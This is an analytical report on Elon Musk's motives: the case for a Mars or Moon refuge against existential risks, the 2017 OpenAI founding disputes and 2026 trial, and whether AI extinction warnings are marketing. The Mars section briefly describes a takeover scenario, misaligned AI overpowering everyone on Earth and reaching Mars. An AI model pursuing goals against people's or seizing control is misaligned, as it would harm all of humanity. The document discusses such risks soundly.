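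The magazine also contrasts Musk's cosmic aims with an estimated 780,000 deaths from the first year of foreign-aid cuts by DOGE, the government cost-cutting office he led. If the estimate is right, the cuts are strong evidence that he lacks a general concern for human life. They are weaker evidence that he doesn't care about extinction, because a person can care about the survival of the species and still neglect people alive now. Critics often accuse longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations, of this neglect.

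Pandemics are a better test, since they threaten both. Musk told a cabinet meeting in February 2025 that his team had accidentally cancelled Ebola prevention and then restored it immediately, though aid officials disputed that it was fully restored. Ebola is very unlikely to kill everyone, but one would expect a man who feared extinction to be especially careful with programmes that detect and contain outbreaks.

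### The Moon comes first

In early 2025 Musk called the Moon "a distraction", according to BGR's *Elon Musk Has Shifted SpaceX's Focus From Its Mars Base*. On 8 February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had already shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon. In the post, quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026), he wrote that this might take less than ten years, whereas a city on Mars would take more than twenty.

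Musk gave a practical reason for putting the Moon before Mars, according to *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* in International Business Times UK. Ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months, when the planets line up, and the trip takes six months. They can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, so engineers can learn from their mistakes much faster. According to Countryman, an Australian newspaper, he still meant to start on the Martian city within five to seven years, but wrote that "the overriding priority" was securing the future of civilisation and that the Moon was faster.

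Someone who wanted insurance might well decide this way, and Sandberg had argued in 2016 that a habitat on the Moon would have nearly the same advantages as one on Mars. The Moon would be a worse refuge from disease, however, because passengers could land after a two-day trip before anyone knew they were ill, while most infections would become apparent during the six-month voyage to Mars.

The shift to the Moon also has commercial explanations. The Space Review notes that SpaceX was already under pressure to speed up the lunar lander it is building for NASA. In its prospectus, SpaceX described the Moon as both a stepping stone to Mars and a way to expand AI computing enormously. Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk told investors about these plans in August 2026, after SpaceX reported a $542 million loss on its launch business.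 The shift made sense for a company with a NASA contract and for a man worried about extinction, so it is weak evidence for either motive.

In October, SpaceX still put the Moon before Mars. Michael Nicholls, a vice president of the company, said in a talk that it would extend its communications network to the Moon and then to Mars, according to Mediasat's *Elon Musk promises SpaceX connectivity across the solar system* (2026). Musk's optimism has also shifted to the Moon. In July, he expected to take up to tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years, according to Folk's *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (2026). He admitted that this number was rather outrageous, since only a dozen or so people had ever been to the Moon.

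### Spending, shares and votes

According to SpaceX's accounts, its capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment, was $7.7 billion on AI, $1.3 billion on satellite internet and $1.1 billion on the space business in the first three months of 2026. AI accounted for 76 percent of the total and the space business for about 10 percent. The 2025 figures are less skewed toward AI, but they are a poor guide to SpaceX's priorities because they include Musk's AI company xAI, which SpaceX did not buy until February 2026.

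SpaceX separately spent $3 billion on Starship research in 2025, nearly three quarters of its space division's revenue. Settling Mars would require a rocket of that kind. But SpaceX also needs Starship to launch its next internet satellites and its planned orbital data centres, so a company with no interest in Mars might have spent the same amount.

Fortune interprets SpaceX as "a Mars company" and everything else as infrastructure for the trip. *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026) explains that a colony would need robots to build it, AI that can work without instructions from Earth, and a communications network. This interpretation may be right, but it allows almost any spending to count as spending on reaching Mars, just as Musk could present any increase in his wealth as serving that goal.

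Gioino also notes that SpaceX gave no timeline for Mars in the prospectus, citing the need for unproven technologies, though it aimed for uncrewed cargo flights as early as 2028. She suggests the board may have designed Musk's billion-share award partly to generate excitement about the share sale. The award has fifteen parts, each with its own target for the company's stock-market value, starting at $500 billion, but Musk keeps none of them without the Martian colony.

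On 22 June those shares were worth $165 billion. Musk already had about five times as many, which can gain value whether or not anyone reaches Mars, so most of his financial incentive is still to raise the share price. He can already vote the billion shares, with ten votes each, although he may never earn them. Those terms would appeal to someone who valued control for its own sake, but also to someone who feared that future shareholders might vote to abandon Mars. In March the board gave him about 302 million more shares on similar terms, but these depend on data centres in space rather than a colony.

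### Sandberg's reply to The Economist

A second home for humanity might be a good idea even if Musk has every motive his critics suspect. Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, assessed the idea separately from Musk's motives by asking whether each of The Economist's objections was correct.

He agreed that natural dangers are small. The average mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans are more numerous, widespread and adaptable than most, so he put the natural risk of extinction at no more than one in a million a year. Even that risk equals an average of 7,200 deaths a year in a population of 7.2 billion.

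He thought human-made dangers were much larger. Nuclear weapons and designed pathogens did not exist a century earlier, and people keep inventing new threats. Unlike asteroids, these threats can be aimed to get past defences. The Economist's billion years is therefore the wrong timescale, because it measures how long Earth will last, not how long people will. A war or plague might leave survivors, but they could be too weak to get through the next disaster.

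Sandberg answered the charge that a refuge on Mars is ignoble by comparing its settlers to villagers in Japan who moved uphill, above the old stones that mark how far past tsunamis reached. The villagers' neighbours may have thought them overcautious, but there was nothing ignoble about moving. He argued that it would be ignoble only to abandon others, and that settlers on Mars would make it more likely that somebody survived to send help. He concluded that a refuge in space is a reasonable idea, but that it is unclear whether it is the best use of the money.

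That conclusion is fair and much more modest than SpaceX's, but his reply also has a gap. He wrote that a second world would at least halve the total risk to humanity if the yearly risk stayed the same, but acknowledged that some dangers would strike both worlds together. How much a colony helps depends largely on how big those shared dangers are.

### Which dangers Mars would cover

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Such catastrophes include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Ord warns that any of the estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The last column of the table is a judgement about a city that no longer depends on Earth.

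| Danger | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Would the city help? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Yes, in most cases |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Yes, unless the war reached Mars |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Partly |
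| AI with goals that conflict with people's | 1 in 10 | Hardly |
| Other known human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | Depends on the danger |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | Unknown |

Settling Mars would help most against the first six dangers, but together they add up to only about 0.3 percent. The threat of asteroids is the most vivid argument for Mars, and SpaceX used the example of the dinosaurs, but Ord thinks a catastrophe from AI is 100,000 times more likely than one from an asteroid or comet. An AI able to overpower everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars as well. Ord says that settling other planets would help with dangers that strike each planet separately, but that war and disease can spread between planets and hostile AI would probably affect them all.

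Engineered pandemics therefore matter most to the case for Mars. The long voyage would act as a quarantine, but an attacker might smuggle a virus aboard or design one that takes a year to cause symptoms. If the city removed half of this danger and all of the first six, it would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, which would be an enormous benefit.

Sandberg's halving requires more than that. If an AI catastrophe would destroy both worlds, but each world separately faced the other dangers in the table, which total about 9 percent, the overall risk would fall from about 18 percent to 11, or by roughly two fifths. Even this smaller drop assumes that the city is already independent and shares no danger with Earth except AI.

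### The wait for self-sufficiency

The city would protect nobody until it was independent. Musk estimated in 2016 that this would take 40 to 100 years, and no ship has left yet. If the city became independent in 2100, it would cover only the last fifth of Ord's century. If the danger is spread evenly over that century, the benefit would shrink from 1 in 50 to 1 in 250. The benefit would grow again in later centuries if people survived to see them.

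The technology is far from ready. Distillations reported that in 2018 the International Space Station's systems recovered 74 percent of its water and about 40 percent of its oxygen, and that NASA considered both rates too low for a journey to Mars. Supporting a city would be much harder. A commenter on Sandberg's post made a useful comparison with Antarctica, which has breathable air and plenty of frozen water. Nobody has built a settlement there that could support itself financially, let alone survive without supplies.

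Sandberg admitted that a plausible business model for settling space is very hard to find. He thought one wealthy person whose hobby was reducing existential risk could pay for the start, but he called this model narrow and fragile. If Sandberg is right, Musk's sincerity does affect the prospects of a Mars city, because a founder who lost interest might withdraw the funding.

### Refuges on Earth

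Becker is right that a damaged Earth would be more habitable than Mars, but that doesn't refute the backup argument. An engineered virus could kill everyone and leave the air, water and soil unharmed. The backup argument depends on whether some group of people would be isolated enough to escape infection.

His point is much stronger as an argument for building refuges on Earth, whose inhabitants could eventually walk outside and plant crops. Sandberg said that experts dispute how well such refuges would work but that they would be cheap compared with settling Mars. If a refuge gave a tenth of the protection of a Mars settlement for a hundredth of the price, to use invented figures, it would be ten times better value. The case for Mars would have to rest on what only distance can provide, such as isolation from a determined attacker. Sandberg also pointed out that sealed habitats developed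 for Mars would make excellent refuges on Earth. That is a benefit of the Mars project, but engineers could equally build and test the habitats on Earth first.

Distillations favors spending the money on preventing disasters instead. Prevention is hard to beat when the danger is known, as with an asteroid that telescopes can find decades in advance. But a refuge may also work against dangers nobody has thought of, whose probability Ord puts at 1 in 30. People who agree about the dangers can reasonably disagree about how to divide the money.

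### New dangers from settlement

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make humanity less safe. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from a planet may be able to push one towards it. On Ord's figures, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of someone using an asteroid as a weapon would be ten times the natural risk from asteroids. Separate worlds might also become enemies, and whoever ran a sealed city would control its air, which would give a tyrant great power.

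One reader who commented on Sandberg's post argues that people are the main threat to people, so settlers would take the problem with them. The reader also fears that belief in a lifeboat would make people compete for places in it and so raise the danger on Earth. Sandberg answered that vaccines don't improve cooperation between people either, and that this is no reason to oppose them unless the money would clearly do more good if spent on cooperation. This is a good reply to the first objection, but he didn't answer the second, which is about harm that the project itself might cause.

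These dangers are hard to quantify, and some are remote. Mars would become a possible threat to Earth at about the same time as it became a useful backup. A small base that relied on Earth for spare parts could hardly fight a war against it, but an independent city with its own ships could.

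## The founding of OpenAI and the evidence from the 2026 trial

Outsiders have to judge Musk's reasons for going to Mars mostly from his public statements. His dispute with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, produced better evidence. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. The lawsuit forced the disclosure of emails, notes of calls and a private journal. Many of these documents date from 2017, when OpenAI was a charity with about 55 staff and its founders had little reason to expect a jury to read what they wrote.

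Musk accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of taking $38 million from him for a charity and then turning the charity into a business to get rich. They replied that Musk had wanted the business too, provided he could run it.

### Warnings before the company existed

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at MIT that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared building it to summoning a demon. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post called *Machine Intelligence, Part 1*. He thought an engineered virus was a more likely disaster but was less likely to kill everyone.

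Neither man ran an AI company at the time, though Musk had invested in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and Y Combinator backed start-ups of many kinds. Still, it is hard to see what either would have sold by frightening people about AI, so the interest hypothesis explains these early warnings poorly. A milder suspicion remains possible, since a person can sincerely fear a technology and also like the idea of being in charge of it.

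In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts of OpenAI's founding in a ruling that FindLaw reproduces as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk, Altman, Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever feared what AI might do, and agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". They also concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Musk distrusted Google partly because of its co-founder Larry Page, who Musk says called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. OpenAI was to work for the public and not be organised "for the private gain of any person".

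The founders were less sure about the legal form. On 20 November 2015 Altman emailed Musk a plan for a non-profit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied within the hour that it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk had never objected to profit as such, and it does show that. But Musk then gave money to a non-profit, and a donor who would have accepted a company at the outset can still object if the charity he funded later becomes one without his consent.

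### Who would control the company

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money than donors would give. Sutskever estimated in July that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk, one of the largest donors, was giving $5 million a quarter, and at that rate he would have needed 500 years to give $10 billion.

Musk agreed that the structure might have to change. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. When OpenAI's software beat leading players of the video game Dota 2 on 11 August, Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for the next step. The founders spent the following weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company, but they were divided over who would control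 it.

Zilis told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent. According to Local News Matters, which covered the trial, Brockman and Sutskever had proposed a split that gave Musk a bare majority and each of them 11 percent. In an email of 13 September about the board he wanted, Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI ends the quotation there in its commentary, but Musk's sentence continues, "but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen people. At sixteen, his four appointees would give him a quarter of the votes, the share he called his minimum.

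The full sentence makes Musk look less domineering, but his plan would also have let him decide whether the change happened. A new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of the four directors Musk could appoint could have stopped the board from growing. His co-founders would have had to trust him to give up control later.

On 20 September, five days after Musk's wealth manager had registered a company, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter signed by himself and Brockman. They warned Musk that the company's structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had said that he didn't want to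 control the final AGI. They feared that he would keep control when the time came, "despite current intent to the contrary", though they didn't accuse him of lying. They also pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job.

Sutskever and Brockman criticized Altman as well. They wrote that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return within two or three years drive their own decisions, and that they hadn't pressed Musk about control because their own shares seemed good enough.

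This letter is the best evidence about motives in the dispute. Its writers were bargaining with Musk, which gave them a reason to make his demands sound dangerous, and appealing to his own fear of dictatorship was a clever way to do it. But bargaining doesn't explain why they also insulted Altman, whose support they needed, or admitted that money had swayed them. They wrote the letter nearly seven years before Musk filed the suit that went to trial.

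Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit, and Brockman told Zilis that he would like to continue with it. Musk later based much of his case on these assurances.

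Musk's own commitment to the non-profit is also open to question. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published during its court battle with him, includes notes of a call in September 2017. Musk's lawyers had quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain essentially a philanthropic endeavour, but in the notes he asks how to "transition from non-profit" to something essentially philanthropic that would also be a company. He added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". That remark is consistent with sincerity, since people who believe they are in the right usually want others to see it too, though a cynic could take it as proof that the mission was publicity. The founders also talked about extinction among themselves, when they had no customers to impress. In the same call, Sutskever suggested making it the company's mission to minimise existential risk by building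 friendly AGI, and Musk liked the idea.

### The $80 billion for Mars

Brockman testified about Musk's motives in court on 5 May 2026. He described a meeting in August 2017 that had begun warmly. Musk had recently given some of the staff Teslas, and Sutskever had painted a picture of one to thank him. When they discussed how to divide the shares, Musk said that his business experience entitled him to a majority. "He said he needed $80 billion to create a city" on Mars, Brockman testified, according to the Cyprus Mail. Musk also said that he would decide when to give up control. He rejected the others' proposal with the words "I decline", then stood up and came over so fast that Brockman thought Musk was about to hit him. Instead, Musk took the painting and walked out.

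Brockman told this story under oath, but he was a defendant whom Musk wanted removed from his job. OpenAI had given a slightly different version in December 2024, when Musk was already suing, in which he said on a call that he didn't care about the shares personally and only needed to accumulate the $80 billion. He may have said it on both occasions. But the figure comes from his opponents' memories, as does their claim that he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI.

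An entry in Brockman's journal partly supports them. On 6 November 2017 he noted a talk with Zilis about how the non-profit could ever raise billions, and wrote that Musk was not going to put his own money on the line because he was "not going to give up on mars". The entry makes it likely that people close to Musk saw Mars as a competing use of his fortune, but it doesn't confirm the $80 billion.

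In the next line of his journal, Brockman asks why Musk wouldn't pay for AGI if he really thought it would come first and change everything. The question has some force, since we would expect a man who put AI above every other danger to fund that work before a city on another planet. But Musk had given more than anyone else seemed willing to give. In the same notes, Brockman recorded him complaining that he hadn't expected to supply 70 percent of OpenAI's cash.

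If Musk did ask for the $80 billion, he saw shares in an AI charity's successor as a way to pay for his Martian city. That would fit poorly with his later description of himself as a donor betrayed by people who wanted money, though he could reply that he wanted the money for Mars rather than for himself.

### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers called Brockman's private files a diary. In the entry they used most, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Just before that, he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose. He then wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

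News reports disagree about when he wrote this. Local News Matters dates it to August 2017. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* gives 21 August 2018, which can't be right, because the entry is about getting out from Musk, who had left the board six months earlier. Atkins (2026), in *What Will Take Me To $1B?*, puts it days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. The judge, who had the exhibit and Brockman's sworn evidence about it, dated it to September 2017 without naming the day.

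How bad the entry looks depends on whether Brockman wrote it before or after 20 September. Until then the founders were openly negotiating a for-profit company, and anyone in his position would have wondered what his share might be worth. After that date he had told Musk's side that he wanted to continue with the non-profit, so the same question would suggest that he was hiding something. When he wrote the entry, he was still weighing whether to accept Musk's terms, which Musk declared "no longer on the table" on 20 September. If the judge has the month right, Brockman therefore probably wrote it before that date.

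The entries for 6 November are more damaging to Brockman because he wrote them after giving his assurances. He and Sutskever had concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. Brockman added, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and wrote that if they became a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He admitted that they wanted Musk out, and predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

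According to OpenAI, Brockman was deciding whether to accept new conditions from Musk, who wanted him and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit, give Musk two more board seats and promise to stay for a time. Brockman thought it would be dishonest to agree and then start a company anyway, so they never agreed. This explains the sentence about a lie well, because Brockman was warning himself against making a promise he might not keep. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* misreports him when it says he called the non-profit mission "a lie".

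This explanation accounts less well for the prediction about Musk's story. If Brockman had been open about his wishes, he would not have expected Musk to be correct in calling him dishonest. OpenAI says that Musk and his closest staff knew that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a company, but that is one party's account. In January 2018 Brockman was still writing to Musk that they should try their best to remain a non-profit.

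Brockman also wrote on 6 November that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and turn it into a company without Musk, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's side treated this as an advance confession. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that Brockman said in court he had been thinking about voting Musk off the board. He said this might have served the mission, but he would have found it hard to look at himself in the mirror. Lopatto (2026), reporting live from the trial, also writes that Brockman said he and Sutskever decided against removing Musk because, although it felt right for the mission, it felt wrong personally. Musk resigned voluntarily the following February.

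The explanation is plausible, because OpenAI would have had to remove Musk from the board before converting without him. But Brockman's words refer to the conversion as well as the removal, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm without Musk in March 2019. Whether that was the act Brockman had called wrong depends on what Musk knew and accepted by then. Altman had sent him draft terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't reply to either, and asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new arm.

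A few days after the passage about moral bankruptcy, Brockman wrote under the heading "our plan" that "it would be nice to be making the ...". The entry shows that the idea appealed to him, but not that he acted on it, since people also use journals to try out ideas and reject them. For the same reason, the journal doesn't show that he acted on his scruples.

### A billion and thirty billion

Brockman told the court on 4 May that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. He had paid nothing for it. The Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* reports that when Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, asked about the journal entry, Brockman said he had faced "a fork in the road" between accepting Musk's terms and starting a separate company. He had thought, "If I can reach a billion dollars, I feel I'm good," and in that case he wouldn't have minded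 which they chose. He added that he was really asking himself which choice would make him happy to get up and work every day.

Molo then asked Brockman why he hadn't given the other $29 billion to the non-profit. Brockman said that he and his colleagues had built OpenAI with "blood, sweat and tears" after Musk left, and that its non-profit now held a stake worth about $200 billion. Molo repeated the question several times, and the judge said that Brockman "hasn't really answered the question".

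The question was fair because Brockman had set the standard himself. If a billion dollars was enough for him, by his own account he could give away most of the rest and lose little that he cared about. He hasn't, which suggests that he cares more about wealth, or the influence that comes with a large holding, than he told the court. The evidence isn't conclusive, since shares in a private company are hard to sell and he may give them away later. Sherwood News reports a smaller case that is easier to judge. In 2015, while asking Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for a donation, Brockman wrote that he would give $100,000 himself. He never did, though he denied in court that he had lied.

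None of this applies to Altman, who has repeatedly said that he owns no shares in OpenAI. If that is true, he can't be motivated by a desire for a stake like Brockman's. But his lack of shares would not explain why he cared so much about being chief executive, which his co-founders asked him in 2017.

### The case against Musk's motives

Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI says he is "motivated by jealousy", regret at having walked away, and a wish to derail a competitor. The evidence cannot settle whether he feels jealousy or regret, but he had a known business interest in derailing a competitor. If he had won, the court could have removed OpenAI's leaders and undone its corporate structure, which would have benefited xAI whether or not he cared about the charity.

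Musk's lawyers tried to keep most evidence about xAI out of the trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), because "Musk's credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". The judge let the jury consider motive when judging a witness's reliability. OpenAI's lawyers also wanted to ask about Musk's possible use of ketamine, arguing that it might have affected his memory of the negotiations. The judge forbade this because they had no other evidence that he used the drug.

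Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for almost fifty years, testified for Musk that the money to be made from AGI could push safety into second place. On cross-examination, he was told that Tesla was working on AGI and asked whether the same incentives would apply to Musk. He said he didn't know what Tesla was doing, but if that was correct, "then, yes". Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had partly used OpenAI's technology to train its models.

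Some evidence points the other way. Musk asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's non-profit, and OpenAI says he turned down several offers of shares in the for-profit arm. Someone after quick money would probably have accepted, and OpenAI had no reason to invent refusals that make him look less greedy. But the shares would not have given him the control he had demanded in 2017, and by 2023 he had his own AI company. Refusing them also left him free to attack OpenAI for seeking profit.

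Musk may have sued partly to hurt a rival, and Brockman may also have misled Musk.

### What the court decided

The court never decided whether Brockman had misled Musk. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. These were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a related claim against Microsoft for helping.

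Musk had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, from when he knew or should have known of the harm. He sued in August 2024, so the cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022. The jurors decided that any harm he had suffered came before those dates. They could reach that conclusion without agreeing on whether Altman and Brockman had wronged him, or why.

The court had come closest to the question of motive in January. Under California law, a promise made with no intention of keeping it can count as fraud, so Brockman's private intentions in 2017 mattered. The judge wrote that his notes "could be read to suggest" that he meant to deceive. She was deciding only whether there was enough of a dispute to hold a trial, and had to interpret the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk. The Next Web dropped "could be read to", which made a permitted interpretation read almost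 like a finding. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, Musk abandoned his fraud claims two days before the trial opened, so the jurors never had to decide whether anyone had set out to deceive him.

After the verdict, both sides claimed more than it established. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. Bill Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said the jury had found the lawsuit to be an after-the-fact contrivance.

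Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that Musk would struggle, because the jury had decided a question of fact, when he learned of the harm, and substantial evidence supported its answer. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported an appeal to that court in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, but only Musk's promise to appeal in his own case. If he does appeal and wins, judges may eventually rule on whether his donations created a charitable trust and whether OpenAI breached it, but they still wouldn't need to decide whether the founders were sincere about the dangers of AI.

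### Mixed motives on paper

The evidence for the main claims varies a great deal in quality.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The founders took AI's dangers seriously in private | Emails from 2015, call notes and letter from September 2017 |
| Musk wanted a majority stake and initial control | Zilis's message and Musk's own email, September 2017 |
| Money influenced Brockman and Sutskever | Their joint letter, September 2017 |
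| Brockman wanted to become a billionaire | His journal, 2017, and his testimony |
| Musk wanted the stake to raise $80 billion for Mars | Recollections of Brockman and OpenAI, after Musk had sued |
| Brockman meant to deceive Musk | Musk's interpretation of the journal, which Brockman disputes |
| Musk sued to help xAI | OpenAI's inference from his financial interest |

The first four show people who had mixed motives and, unusually, wrote them down at the time. They also rule out each side's simplest story, in which one party cared about humanity and the other about money.

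Brockman's wish for a billion dollars doesn't show that OpenAI's founders never feared AI. Musk and Altman had given their warnings more than two years earlier, and neither of them wrote the journal. Brockman seems to have been concerned about both money and the danger of AI. In January 2018, a few months after the entry about the billion, he wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He was asking Musk to support a major expansion, so this is weaker evidence than the letter of September 2017, in which he had less to gain from what he admitted.

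The wish also does not show that money governed what OpenAI did next. Someone who wanted only to get rich would have turned OpenAI into a company that investors could buy into, but so would someone who wanted only to build safe AGI before Google did and believed it would take $10 billion. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, and no donor had offered anything close to that. Creating the for-profit arm is therefore poor evidence for either motive.

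Decisions about the terms of OpenAI's for-profit structure are more useful evidence, because the two motives favour different terms. OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would cap investors' profits and put its mission before their returns. But the cap was "north of $250 billion", according to the judge's order on FindLaw, and only returns above it would be shared with the non-profit, so the limit was hardly a sacrifice. In early 2022 Altman also discussed a plan with Microsoft to remove the non-profit from formal control. Yet when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit kept the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors, The Next Web reports, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A journal from 2017 can't show how much of that outcome the founders wanted and how much the officials required.

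## Are warnings of extinction by AI a sales pitch?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a seven-post thread on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10 percent, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that companies were improving AI too fast for safety work to keep up, and that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*.

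Amodei had already put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, a figure that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and commentators asked who would profit from the alarm. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some called the essay a marketing ploy, while others complained that it did not go nearly far enough.

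The sceptics make four charges. They could all be true at once, but each predicts something different, so evidence against one may not affect the others.

| Charge | What the companies would gain | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Customers and investors think the product is extremely powerful | Companies spread the warnings as widely as they can |
| Distraction | Less pressure over the harm AI does now | Concern about present harms falls when talk of extinction rises |
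| Regulatory capture | Rules that protect them from competitors | Companies ask for rules that cost their rivals more than themselves |
| Liability | The public pays for accidents | Companies ask for legal immunity, limits on damages or public money |

### Advertising

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the best case for the first charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that investors who have put huge sums into AI need to believe it is the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. He says the danger may be real and doesn't accuse Amodei or Coxon of lying, but he says their warnings help to sell the product, "intentional or not".

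Some of Amodei's writing about AI's dangers does promote his company's products. In an essay of June 2026, he called his own company's Claude Mythos Preview the best example of AI's power and risks, and wrote that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". A reader could take that as a warning or as a recommendation. When he published a second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 30 November, the share prices of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he had written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons and that Claude had sped up the work. The essay was about danger and persuaded investors that Claude was capable, but the passage that alarmed them was about office software, not extinction.

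Serazio's own research suggests otherwise. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. If fear of extinction sold AI, one would expect some commercials to use it. He could reply that the warnings are meant for investors rather than customers. But the journalist Jonathan Cook, a critic of the industry, thinks news of runaway AI agents has frightened investors more than it has impressed them.

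The companies also don't act as if they want the message spread. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says that they discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He offers this as evidence against both the advertising and the capture charges. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the American securities regulator that the company's agreements kept staff from reporting safety risks.

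A cynic could reply that companies want a chief executive to deliver the warning because he will add that his own firm is the careful one. Warnings from employees may be harder to explain as marketing, because employees can be less tactful about the company. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI pursue the goals people intend), supported his warning. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent and acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

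### Distraction from present harms

Timnit Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation and child sexual abuse material.

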